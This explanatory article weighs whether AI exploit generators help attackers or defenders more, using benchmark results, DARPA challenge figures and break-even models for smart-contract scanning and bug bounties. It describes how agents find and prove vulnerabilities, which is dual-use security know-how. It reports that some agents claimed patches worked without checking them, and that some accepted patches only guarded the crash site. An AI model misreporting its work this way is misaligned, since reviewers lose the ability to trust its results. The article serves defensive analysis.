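# AI exploit generators and software self-audit: whether attackers or defenders gain more

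## What is an exploit generator, and why can the same tool attack and defend?

An exploit generator is software that finds a vulnerability in a program, or starts from a known one, and automatically produces a working exploit for it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner meant to forbid. An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses the flaw to do so. Computer scientists built the first complete generators around 2011. For more than a decade, these handled only narrow kinds of flaws, and human specialists did the rest. Systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now handle a much wider range.

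An attacker can run an exploit generator against a company's software and use the output to break in. The company can run the same tool against that software to learn which flaws are real, then repair them. A self-audit is a security test that an owner runs, or orders, on its own software.

Suppose a café chain has a phone app that gives customers a voucher for a free coffee after ten purchases. The till accepts the voucher without checking whether the customer has already used it. The missing check is a vulnerability, and using the voucher twice to get two free coffees is an exploit. If one of the chain's programmers does this on a test copy of the system, with an invented customer, the result is a proof of concept, an exploit meant to show that the flaw is real without touching a live target. The flaw is a zero-day until the chain learns about it. The repair, a few lines of code that mark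 each voucher as spent, is a patch. After the chain publishes the patch, the flaw becomes an n-day, which is publicly known but still open at every café that has not installed the update.

### Detecting, proving and repairing

People often speak of "finding a bug" as if it were one job. It covers at least two, and repair is another again.

Detection produces a suspicion, which may be wrong. A scanner or a human reader might see that the voucher code doesn't check for earlier use and report a flaw. If a central server that the scanner never saw refuses used vouchers, the report is a false positive, and investigating it wastes time. *AEG* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2011) describes a C program that copies 12 bytes into a space declared as 10 bytes. This is an error in the source code, but modern compilers round both spaces up to 16 bytes, so in practice the copy overwrites nothing and doesn't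 help an attacker.

*Beyond Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for 4,364 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) that had been reported as vulnerable. About 75% of them could not be exploited, either because the report was mistaken or because the flaw posed no practical risk.

Exploit generators get their name from the step in which they prove a flaw is real by making the software do something it should not allow. Criminals have an obvious use for this, but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that defenders can also use exploitation to check whether a patch has closed a flaw.

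CSET warns against "patching the exploit" when repairing a program. Suppose the café's programmer makes the voucher button go grey after one tap. That stops the original trick, but a customer with a screenshot of the voucher on a second phone can still get two coffees because the program still lacks the necessary check. For this reason, Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, reruns the original proof against a repaired program, then also feeds the program hidden inputs and compares its behaviour with that of the version the maintainers fixed themselves.

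Researchers now score these jobs separately. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) gave AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and act on the results, Detect, Exploit and Patch tasks. The tasks were built around 40 flaws for which companies had paid bug bounties, or rewards to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) is larger and uses 920 past vulnerabilities from 139 open-source projects. Half of its tasks involved more than 613,000 lines of code, but the median correct patch changed seven lines. In one setting, the agents received a ready-made proof of the flaw and the crash report it produced, and only had to write the repair. In the other, they received the code and the means to build it, and had to find, prove and repair a flaw, normally within 90 minutes and $10 of model use.

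| Model | Repairs the flaw, given a proof | Finds and proves a flaw | Finds, proves and repairs a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no spending limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% |

These models have since had stronger successors, but the results still show that finding and proving a flaw is harder than repairing it. Nearly all the failures came before repair began. GPT-5.4 proved a flaw in 67.9% of tasks and went on to produce an acceptable patch in 65.9%. Attackers and defenders both have to find and prove flaws, so they share the harder part of the work. Without the $10 limit, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate at finding, proving and patching a flaw rose from 37.9% to 62.6%.

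The repair figures are somewhat inflated because Shi and colleagues accepted any patch that stopped the crash and let the project's own tests pass. A small fraction of the accepted patches only added a guard at the point of the crash and left the underlying defect in place. The researchers advise treating an agent's patch as a candidate for human review.

### How the loop works

A modern generator works by trial and error. It searches the code for places where outside input could do harm and reads the surrounding functions. It hypothesizes what would go wrong and under which conditions, then writes a test, runs it against an isolated copy of the program and reads the result. If the test fails, the generator uses the error message in its next attempt.

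In the café's case, the agent would notice that no line of code records a redemption and guess that a voucher works twice. It starts a private copy of the system and redeems one voucher twice in a row. The second attempt fails because the till rejects two orders from one customer within a minute. The agent reads the rejection, moves the test clock forward and tries again, and a second free coffee appears on the receipt. The agent had to run the test to learn that the voucher works twice only if the orders are more than a minute apart.

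KASS, Zhang and colleagues' system for smart contracts, explicitly divides the work among three agents. The first writes a plan that states its assumptions and a measurable goal, the second turns the plan into a test, and the third runs the test on a simulated blockchain. If the test fails for a trivial reason, such as a coding error, the third agent fixes it and runs it again. If the plan itself looks unworkable, the first agent writes a new one. KASS produced working exploits for 94% of 104 contracts from a standard collection, and for 9 of 11 contracts with officially catalogued real-world flaws.

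Shi and colleagues read 200 runs and found several ways the loop fails. Some agents located the right region of code but could not trace how input would reach it. Others gave up after a few wrong guesses or resorted to feeding the program arbitrary data. Simply retrying rarely helped, because the agent tended to repeat its mistakes. Starting over with a summary of the failed run and an explanation of why it failed raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5, with no spending limit, from 34.1% to 41.2%.

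They also saw agents claim that a patch worked without having checked it. An agent's claim of success is therefore weak evidence, so a good generator confirms the result with something outside the language model. For memory errors, where a program reads or writes data in the wrong place, this is usually a sanitizer, a set of checks that the compiler builds into the program and that halt it with a report as soon as an error occurs. For smart contracts, it can be a balance that changed when it should not have. Anyone can reproduce the halt or the balance change, even though the model may misunderstand why its exploit works.

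That is why a successful run removes most false positives, though not all. The test copy may lack a defence that the live system has, or the crash may be harmless. A failed run shows only that this tool found no exploit within its budget. As CSET notes, the absence of a working exploit does not prove that software is secure, and no general method can decide for every program whether some path through it leads to an exploitable state.

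A positive result helps both sides because it shows that a suspected flaw can be exploited. The owner of a large program may face hundreds of reports and has to triage them, sorting the real from the false and ranking the real ones by urgency. A report with a working demonstration gets priority. An attacker also has to sort through suspected flaws to find the ones that work, since the others bring no gain.

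### From AEG to the AI Cyber Challenge

AEG, the system that Avgerinos and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, contained no language model. It relied on symbolic execution, a technique that runs a program with algebraic unknowns in place of real input and collects the conditions an input must meet to reach each point in the code. Avgerinos and colleagues could then state the whole problem as one formula. An exploit is any input ε for which

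Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

The first condition holds if ε puts the program in an unsafe state, such as writing outside its memory. The second holds if the program then runs the attacker's instructions. A solver looked for an ε that met both conditions, and AEG then ran the program on any ε the solver found to confirm that the exploit worked.

A program with loops can have infinitely many paths, so AEG searched only where exploits were likely, such as among inputs long enough to overflow part of memory. It produced 16 exploits across 14 open-source projects, two of them for previously unknown vulnerabilities. It generated one of the 16, against a networking utility of about 3,400 lines of code, in less than a second.

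AEG needed the source code, did not try to defeat standard protections such as the random placement of data in memory, and handled only attacks that take over a program's control flow. Someone would have had to write the café's voucher rule as a formula before AEG could look for a way around it. A language model can often infer such a rule from the code and its comments, which is a large part of what has changed since.

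Avgerinos and colleagues already saw both uses. They wrote that their results refuted the belief that untrained attackers would struggle to create zero-day exploits. They also proposed that defenders feed generated exploits into programs that write input filters, so that a filter could exist before the first real attack. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a later article on this line of research, puts the defensive aim first, which is to find security-critical bugs so that people can fix them before anyone else finds them.

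In 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which rival computer systems looked for flaws, used them to attack one another and patched their own copies without human help. The winner was Mayhem, a successor to AEG with roots in the same Carnegie Mellon group. A 2015 talk at the security conference hack.lu had listed AEG, Mayhem and the upcoming contest as the existing work on automated exploitation, and described this work as limited to restricted models of computing. The contest also used a restricted model, with programs written specially for it.

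The second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and used real software. Teams built autonomous systems around language models to find and patch flaws in C and Java projects, according to *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of the contest. For the final, DARPA hid 63 artificial flaws in the code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven teams' systems together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68% of the total), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities, and the teams supplied patches for 11.

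DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. The slides of its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* define this as the cost of one scoring success, which could be a proof, a patch, a correct assessment of a bug report or a bundle of these, so it is not the cost per flaw. Computing for the whole final cost $359,000, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, although that total includes seven teams paying to find many of the same ones. Even $5,000 is modest beside the largest bug bounties, which reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

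In a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, the finalists used their systems to find another 83 vulnerabilities in software already in use, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

### The present level

The usual benchmark for progress since then is *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, assembled at the University of California, Berkeley. In the main task, an agent receives the unpatched code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The input counts only if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one, which excludes crashes caused by other flaws. Human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report.

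In 2025, the best combination without extended reasoning used Claude Sonnet 4 and solved 17.9% of the tasks. GPT-5 with extended reasoning solved 22.0%. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber reached 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. By August, the leaderboard showed 86.3% for MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines GPT-5.4 with the company's own small security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash.

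Microsoft had advertised that same system with a score of 96%. Suleyman and Gallot (2026) explain in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* that this score counts any crash from any flaw. The score is 90.4% if the system may submit several inputs and at least one must hit a known flaw in the test set. It is 86.3% if the system must choose a single input, as the leaderboard has required since July 2026. The single-input score matters most to an owner with little time for triage. An attacker who can try ten inputs on a private copy of the program loses little if nine of them fail.

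Scores on CyberGym are now near the maximum, so it can measure little further progress. Depthfirst argues that some of the remaining failures come from faults in the test itself, such as descriptions that do not match the patch. The main task also gives the agent a description of the flaw, so a high score does not by itself show that the agent can discover new ones. Wang and colleagues' agents did find 34 zero-days during the 2025 study, some by accident while trying to reproduce other flaws. In announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model could find and then exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

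A crash is also only the mildest form of exploit. To steal data or take over a machine, an attacker usually has to turn the crash into control, which is harder for models. Anthropic describes a follow-on to CyberGym, called ExploitGym, that tests this step on 898 vulnerabilities, all now patched. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym. By November 2026 its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, had reached 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026). OpenAI reports a score of 100% for its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on a different exploitation test, ExploitBench. Both attacker and owner therefore have more to do after proving that a bug exists, and for 2026 models writing the patch has been easier than gaining control. The owner's advantage may be short-lived because exploitation scores are rising fast.

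### What decides who benefits

Attackers and defenders get the same output from the same tool, so who benefits depends on circumstances outside it, such as who can run it. DARPA arranged for the finalists' systems to become open source, which made them available to both volunteer maintainers and attackers. OpenAI initially limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved applicants.

It also matters who runs the tool first. An owner can scan code before release, when outsiders cannot see it, and pays only for the scan. After release, either side may scan first, and attackers can use a published patch to work out where to look on machines that lack it. Even an owner who scans first may miss flaws that an attacker later finds. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 found, proved and repaired some flaw in 65.9% of tasks, but its patch removed the flaw the benchmark targeted in only 22.2% of tasks. In the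 other successful tasks, it repaired different flaws in the same projects.

Finally, an attacker can act on the result more easily than a defender can. A thief needs only one working exploit and nobody's permission. An owner has to confirm the report, write a patch, test it and install it on every machine that runs the software. A researcher who finds a flaw in someone else's project must first persuade its maintainers to start that work. Anthropic's disclosure record (2026) shows that by 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, or about 12%. Some of the reports were still within the period Anthropic allows for a fix.

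## If both sides scan the same code, who profits more?

Nobody can say exactly what the café's voucher flaw is worth, because that depends on how many customers learn the trick, how much coffee they drink and how soon the chain notices. Most software has the same problem on a larger scale, because a break-in leads to stolen records, lost customers and repair bills that are hard to estimate. To compare the profits of attackers and defenders, researchers have therefore turned to smart contracts, the blockchain programs that hold and move money.

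A smart contract's balance is public, and often so is its source code. The contract carries out loans, trades and transfers automatically, with no bank clerk to stop a suspicious one, so someone who exploits a flaw can take the money directly. Researchers can estimate what a flaw is worth by running the exploit on a copy of the blockchain from a given day and measuring how much the attacker's account gains. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research training programs, did this in 2025 for past thefts. They found that the attacker's revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time and had no meaningful correlation with the complexity of the code.

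### A1 and the tenfold gap

In *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (2025, revised January 2026), Gervais and Zhou built an exploit generator called A1 and asked who would gain from running it. A1 gives a language model a contract's address and six tools, including ones that fetch the source code, read the contract's current state and run a candidate exploit on a copy of the blockchain. The model has five attempts and receives the result of each. A run counts as a success only if the exploit makes a profit.

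Gervais and Zhou tested A1 on 36 past incidents from two blockchains, Ethereum and Binance Smart Chain. They ran it twice per incident with each of six language models, for 432 runs in all. At least one run succeeded on 26 of the 36 incidents. A1 solved 17 of the 27 incidents that came from an existing benchmark, VERITE. ItyFuzz, an older tool that tries large numbers of inputs without a language model, solved 10.

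The simulated takings totalled $9.33 million, but $8.59 million of that came from one incident, the 2021 theft from the exchange Uranium. The other 25 solved incidents were worth about $736,000 together. OpenAI's o3-pro had apparently memorised the Uranium theft. When Gervais and Zhou deleted the contract's working code and left little more than its name and address, o3-pro still described the flaw precisely.

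| Model | Mean cost of a run | Incidents solved in one run (of 36) | Incidents solved in two runs (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | $3.59 | 18 | 23 |
| o3 | $0.35 | 17 | 19 |
| Gemini Pro | $0.56 | 8 | 12 |
| R1 | $0.10 | 6 | 10 |
| Gemini Flash | $0.03 | 4 | 8 |
| Qwen3 MoE | $0.03 | 6 | 8 |

To compare the two sides, Gervais and Zhou imagine an attacker and a bounty hunter, an outsider who reports flaws for a reward. Both scan the same contracts with the same tool, and each scan costs c. A share ρ of the contracts contains an exploitable flaw. This share is the incidence rate. Both scanners find every such flaw, and each has an even chance of getting there first. An attacker who wins takes the exploit's full value, V. A bounty hunter who wins receives a share of it, b. Each side's average payoff per scan is its chance of winning a prize, times the prize, minus the cost:

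Attacker: ρV/2 − c

Bounty hunter: ρbV/2 − c

An attacker breaks even on scanning at an exploit value of V = 2c/ρ and a bounty hunter at V = 2c/(ρb), where c is the cost of a scan, ρ is the share of contracts that are vulnerable, and b is the bounty as a share of the exploit value. Gervais and Zhou set c at $3, ρ at 0.1% and b at 10%, so the attacker breaks even at $6,000 and the hunter at $60,000. If a typical flaw is worth something between those figures, only attackers have a financial reason to look for it. A $100,000 theft would also fund about 33,000 further scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would fund about 3,300.

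The tenfold gap follows from the assumption that hunters earn a tenth of what thieves do (b = 0.1). Dividing one break-even value by the other cancels c and ρ and leaves 1/b, so the gap would be the same for a cheaper tool, a better tool or a team of humans.

### How sound are the numbers?

Gervais and Zhou describe the $3 as the 95th percentile of scan costs, a level that only one run in twenty should exceed. Yet they give $3.59 as the mean cost of an o3-pro run. Elsewhere, they describe the $3 as an infrastructure allowance added to the 95th percentile.

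Even $3.59 is probably too low for scanning live contracts. Every contract in the test had a flaw, so more than half of the o3-pro runs succeeded early. On a live blockchain, the agent would find nothing in nearly every contract and would use all five attempts. The paper's average costs for o3-pro's five attempts add up to $5.16, which would raise the break-even values to $10,320 for the attacker and $103,200 for the hunter. For o3, which solved almost as many incidents in a single run, the five attempts add up to only $0.44, and the break-even values fall to $880 and $8,800. None of these figures includes infrastructure costs.

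Gervais and Zhou also make a more detailed estimate, in which a defender with A1 races human thieves who lack it. They allow for failed runs and late starts, and credit the defender with the full value of the exploit, up to $20,000. They write that o3-pro stays profitable at an incidence rate of 0.1% even when it starts 30 days late, but the caption of their chart gives 0.6%, and their formula supports the caption. Even if o3-pro starts only seven days late, it has a 21.0% chance of producing a working exploit before the thief strikes. At an incidence rate of 0.1%, each scan would then bring in at most 0.001 × 0.21 × $20,000 = $4.20, but would cost at least $6.59 including infrastructure.

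Assuming even odds is another simplification, and it favors the hunter, who has to get the owner to act before the attacker strikes. If hunters win only one race in four, the attacker's break-even value falls to $4,000 and the hunter's rises to $120,000. With a 10% bounty, hunters would have to win ten races out of eleven for the two values to be equal.

This mattered less when thieves were slower. Gervais and Zhou could date when the flaw originated in about half of their incidents, and in half of those it had been open for more than 24 days before the theft. An o3-pro run took 34 minutes on average. Once attackers have such tools too, a hunter can no longer count on having weeks before a theft.

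The model also leaves out labour, as Gervais and Zhou acknowledge. Only one scan in a thousand finds anything, so a hunter who spends ten hours on each real finding, at $100 an hour, adds just $1 to the average cost of a scan. False positives can cost much more. If 5% of scans raise a false alarm that takes an hour to dismiss, they add $5 per scan, more than the scan itself costs. A1 should raise few false alarms, because it discards any exploit that makes no money on the copied blockchain. In *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) see an emerging advantage for attackers here, because defenders have to check every reported flaw by hand.

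The comparison leaves out some factors that reduce the attacker's profit. A thief may be caught or fail to turn stolen tokens into spendable money. If that risk makes a stolen dollar worth only 50 cents to the thief, the attacker's break-even value doubles to $12,000, and the gap shrinks from tenfold to fivefold.

### What would a larger bounty change?

If a scan costs $3, a hunter who finds one flaw per thousand scans and loses half the races needs an average reward of $6,000 per flaw to break even. That is 30% of the money in a contract that holds $20,000, but only 0.06% in one that holds $10 million. A 10% bounty on a $1 million contract would bring the hunter $50 per scan on average. The gap that Gervais and Zhou describe therefore leaves small contracts exposed, while large ones with ordinary bounties are already worth a hunter's time.

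*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) treats the contest as a race in which both sides choose how hard to search. It builds on a 2024 model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, in which a higher bounty for severe flaws makes honest researchers search harder. The researchers then find more flaws first, so attackers succeed less often.

The strength of this effect in practice is less certain. Sridhar and Ng, cited by Oyama and colleagues, estimated from more than 3,800 programme-months of data on the bounty platform HackerOne that the supply of reports responds only weakly to bounty size. They infer that researchers mostly have motives other than money. A firm that scans thousands of contracts with an agent may well be more sensitive to bounty size, since each scan costs money and brings little reputation or enjoyment.

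Hunters also face requirements that don't apply to attackers, who never file reports. Bounty platforms have introduced deposits, limits on the number of reports and demands for a working proof, mostly to hold back large numbers of poor AI-written reports. In Oyama and colleagues' main numerical example, stricter rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If handling reports costs the software's owner nothing, the owner's total cost from break-ins and bounties rises by 9%. If handling reports is expensive enough, the rules save the owner money overall because fewer reports arrive. The rules do the most harm to owners who would lose the most in a break-in.

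An exploit generator meets at least one of these demands with almost no extra work, because it produces a working proof. That should favour hunters who use such tools over those who report suspected bugs without checking them.

According to a press article about A1 archived by the AI Incident Database, Gervais and Zhou's argument implies that either bounties must approach the value of the exploit or scanning must become ten times cheaper for defenders. Neither remedy is necessary if the owner does the scanning.

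### The owner's payoff

The "defender" in Gervais and Zhou's comparison is a bounty hunter, who earns a tenth of the exploit's value. The code's owner is in a much better position, because an owner who finds the bug avoids the whole loss. An owner who scans before release also doesn't have to race attackers to find it.

Gervais and Zhou do not work out this case. The calculation here extends their model and is not theirs. Let L be the loss from an attack, s the chance that the scan finds an existing flaw, and a the chance that someone would attack the flaw if it stayed in place. The owner's average gain from a scan is

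ρsaL − c

If detection is perfect and an attack is certain, s and a both equal 1, and the owner breaks even at L = c/ρ = $3,000. That is half the attacker's break-even point and a twentieth of the hunter's.

Real tools miss some flaws, and attackers don't target every flaw. The table keeps c at $3 and ρ at 0.1%. In its last column, the attacker's tool and the hunter's both find the same half of the flaws and miss the rest.

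| Who scans | Break-even value if the tool finds every flaw | Break-even value if the tool finds half |
|---|---|---|
| Owner before release, attack certain | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Owner before release, half of flaws attacked | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Attacker, even odds | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Bounty hunter, even odds, 10% bounty | $60,000 | $120,000 |

The owner's break-even value is lower than the attacker's as long as more than half of the unfixed flaws would be attacked. It is also lower than the hunter's unless that share drops below 5%.

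Half is a fair estimate of o3-pro's detection rate, since it solved 18 of 36 incidents in one run, though memory helped it with at least one. The rate depends heavily on the type of flaw. Across all six models, A1 succeeded in 44% of runs on errors in a contract's general logic but 12% on errors in how it accounts for tokens. Huang and colleagues tested three newer agents on 387 vulnerable contracts, and the agents identified the cause of the flaw only 23.5% of the time. At that rate, an owner who was certain to be attacked would break even at about $12,800.

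The chance of attack depends partly on how much a contract holds. Thieves have little reason to scan a contract that holds less than they need to break even, so the owner of a very small contract has little to lose and is unlikely to be attacked. Above that amount, each additional thief with a scanner makes an attack more likely and increases the owner's gain from scanning first.

The owner also pays for checking false alarms. If 5% of scans raise one and each takes $100 of a programmer's time, the owner's best-case cost rises from $3,000 to $8,000. Repairs add to that cost only when a scan finds a real flaw.

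A more serious objection is that the money in a contract usually belongs to its users. An owner who bears only a tenth of the loss, through damaged reputation or compensation payments, would break even at $30,000 in the best case. An anonymous owner who can walk away may bear almost none of it. The owner is then best placed to scan but has little financial reason to, unless users or investors insist.

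### One clean scan is not enough

Gervais and Zhou gave each language model a second run. With o3-pro, this raised the number of solved incidents from 18 to 23. Using the same tool on the same code, the second run solved 5 (28%) of the 18 incidents that the first had missed. So even if a first scan finds nothing, the same tool may find an exploit on a second.

A second scan is worth less than the first. If an attack is certain and each scan costs $3, the first scan pays for itself when at least $6,000 is at stake, and the second when the stake is at least $21,600. Many contracts hold far more than that, so their owners should scan repeatedly.

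The same two figures apply to an attacker who has no rivals and uses the same tool. Scanning becomes profitable at $6,000 if the owner never scanned the contract, and at $21,600 if the owner scanned it once and fixed what the scan found. One $3 scan by the owner therefore makes the contract much less attractive to this attacker. It gives less protection against an attacker who has a stronger tool or returns a year later with a better model.

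Timing matters especially for smart contracts because, as Huang and colleagues point out, deployed contracts are immutable by design, so an owner who finds a flaw after release often cannot simply patch it.

Owners may also be able to make the attacker's scans less productive than their own. Huang and colleagues propose deploying contracts so that the source code stays public but the running program is spread over several blockchain addresses. An outsider's agent has to work out how the pieces fit together before it can look for flaws, while the owner and its hired auditors already know. In their tests, this cut the rate at which agents named the cause of a flaw from 23.5% to 6.6%. If finding exploits became harder in the same proportion, the break-even value for an attacker without rivals would rise from about $12,800 to about $45,500. But bounty hunters would face the same difficulty, so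 an owner who deploys a contract this way gets less help from outsiders.

### A test on 2,849 live contracts

A1's incidence rate was an estimate from past incidents, not from scanning live contracts. In the archived article, Zhou said A1 had not yet found any zero-days in the wild. Xiao and colleagues ran a more direct test with SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. After measuring ten models on those known cases, they ran two agents on copies of contracts with no known flaws.

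Of the 9.4 million contracts deployed on Binance Smart Chain between April and October 2025, the scan covered the 2,849 that implemented a standard type of token, had traded in September, had published their source code and had at least $1,000 available for trading. Scanning all 9.4 million at the same price per contract would have cost about $11.5 million.

On 3 October 2025, an agent running GPT-5 scanned each of the 2,849 contracts once, at a total cost of $3,476, or $1.22 per scan. It found two zero-days and produced exploits for them worth $3,694. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found two. Two flaws in 2,849 contracts is an incidence rate of 0.07%, close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou had assumed. The true rate could be higher because the agents may have missed some flaws. With only two finds, sampling error alone also allows a rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.25%.

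An attacker using GPT-5 would have made a profit of $218, but only by winning both races. With even odds, as in Gervais and Zhou's model, the expected revenue falls to $1,847 and the attacker loses $1,629. A bounty hunter paid 10% of the value of both exploits would have received $369 and lost $3,107, even without any rivals. The bounty would have had to be 94% of the exploits' value to cover the cost of the scans.

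In reality, nobody was available to pay a bounty. One flaw was in a token contract, where a function meant only to estimate rewards actually credited them to whoever called it. Xiao and colleagues wrote to the developers and got no reply. While they were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a blockchain security group, an anonymous well-meaning hacker recovered the money and returned it to its owners.

The other contract let people launch their own tokens but did not check who was entitled to withdraw the fees. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact its developer. Four days after the agent discovered the flaw, a real attacker independently exploited it and took about $1,000. The developer could have found the same flaw before release for about $1.22.

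Scanning all 2,849 contracts would have cost their owners $3,476 in total and avoided losses of $3,694, so at October's balances they would barely have come out ahead. But balances change, and in June the reward flaw alone could have yielded nearly $19,000, according to Xiao and colleagues. With that figure, the avoidable losses come to about $7 per contract, nearly six times the cost of the scan. Scanning before release also protects whatever the contract holds later, while an attacker can take only what is there on the day of the attack.

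### What have newer models changed?

No published 2026 study repeats the scan of unselected contracts at current prices. The newer figures come from contracts with known flaws, so they measure detection and takings better than the cost of finding one flawed contract among a thousand sound ones. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench in May with 12 exploits that had come to light since January. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, given eight tries at each, for $35 million in simulated takings. Simulated takings by Anthropic's models have doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. The best agent in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) spent $2.39 per case, in the same range as the 2025 figures.

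Exploit revenue has grown partly because newer systems get more money from the same flaw. A1's best exploits made about $109,000 in total on five of the incidents it solved. *EvoPoC* (2026), which describes a newer exploit generator, reports about $354,000 for the same five. V therefore depends on the attacker's skill as well as the contract's balance. A higher V makes scanning more profitable for attackers and raises the loss that an owner can avoid.

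Scans of a given quality are likely to get cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text, and Xiao and colleagues found that the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. If c in Gervais and Zhou's model fell from $3 to 30 cents, the attacker's break-even value would drop from $6,000 to $600, the hunter's from $60,000 to $6,000 and the owner's best case from $3,000 to $300. The ratios would stay the same, but different contracts would be at risk. Contracts worth between $600 and $6,000 would become profitable to attack, while hunters still couldn't profit from them. Hunters could profit for the first time from contracts worth between $6,000 and $60,000.

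Obscurity offers less protection for the same reason. zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic code, says programs built on advanced cryptography used to be fairly safe because few attackers understood them and easier targets held more money. The firm reports that the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits happened in 2026. These circuits are programs that prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. In one case, friendly hackers used the flaw to rescue about $1.5 million.

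The comparison between thief and hunter is much less clear outside the blockchain. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that cheaper bug-finding does not directly make attackers more capable, since they can often get in more cheaply with stolen passwords, known flaws or an insider's help. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software may also have to sell the exploit, because there is no balance to withdraw. Oyama and colleagues cite research by Allodi showing that underground markets pay prices comparable to or higher than legitimate bounties. Such a seller could earn far less than ten times what an honest hunter does. The owner's incentive doesn't shrink in the same way, since a break-in can cost a company many times what the thief paid for the exploit.

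## Does more bug-finding on both sides end up helping defenders?

Owners and attackers will keep scanning the same programs for years, with better tools each year. One optimistic argument is that owners win in the end, because a release of a program contains a finite number of flaws and each one the owner repairs is gone for good. Once owners have repaired everything a good tool can find, an attacker with the same tool finds nothing.

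The argument that more bug-finding helps defenders assumes that flaws are limited in number, that defenders find the same ones as attackers, that fixes reach users, and that new code doesn't add flaws as fast as old ones disappear. Most measurements relevant to these assumptions predate language models. They record what human researchers found, sometimes with automated testing, so they are only a rough guide to what exploit generators will do.

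### Does the stock of flaws run down?

If a release has a limited stock of flaws, people should find fewer of them as it ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), looked for such a decline in records of human discoveries. He took four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and counted the flaws that people reported in each quarter after release. He found no statistically reliable fall in any of them. He then grouped flaws by the year in which they entered the code, and only those from 1999 clearly became rarer with age. Even when he pooled all the data and ignored biases that exaggerate depletion, his fitted curve implied that it took about 2.8 years for half the flaws to come to light. (Rescorla himself gives 2.5 years in one passage and 3.5 in another.)

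Rescorla's database could make old flaws look newer than they were, because it sometimes listed only the recent versions they affected. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), avoided this by tracing 140 flaws through the change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long focused on security. Of these, 87 were already in the version released in May 1998. People reported 58 of the old flaws in the first half of the 7.5-year study and 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the reports suggested that 67.6% of the old flaws had been found by the end. But the rate of reporting fell slowly, and half of the old flaws survived for at least 2.6 years.

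In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became more secure with age, which makes depletion more believable, at least for projects that work hard on security.

Neither Rescorla nor Ozment and Schechter could measure how hard people were looking for bugs. A steady number of reports might come from more and more people searching a shrinking stock of bugs, and a falling number might mean that people had lost interest. AI scans have a known cost, so scanning one large program repeatedly, for the same money each time, could settle whether its bugs are running out. Nobody appears to have published such a series of scans. The closest is Gervais and Zhou's test of A1, in which o3-pro's second run added far fewer solved incidents than its first, but each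 incident was a separate contract with a known flaw.

A better model may also find flaws that earlier ones could never have reached. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, written by a security vendor with a commercial interest in the answer, accepts that the number of flaws is finite but argues that we are nowhere near finding them all. AISLE says each more capable model exposes another layer of flaws, and that a decade of continuous automated analysis of the same targets is still producing findings. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses the more radical possibility that vulnerabilities could be "dense" in the mathematical sense. Fractions are dense because there is always another one between any two. A fixed release on a real computer can't contain infinitely many flaws, but it could contain far more than anyone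 will ever find.

### Do defenders find the flaws that attackers hold?

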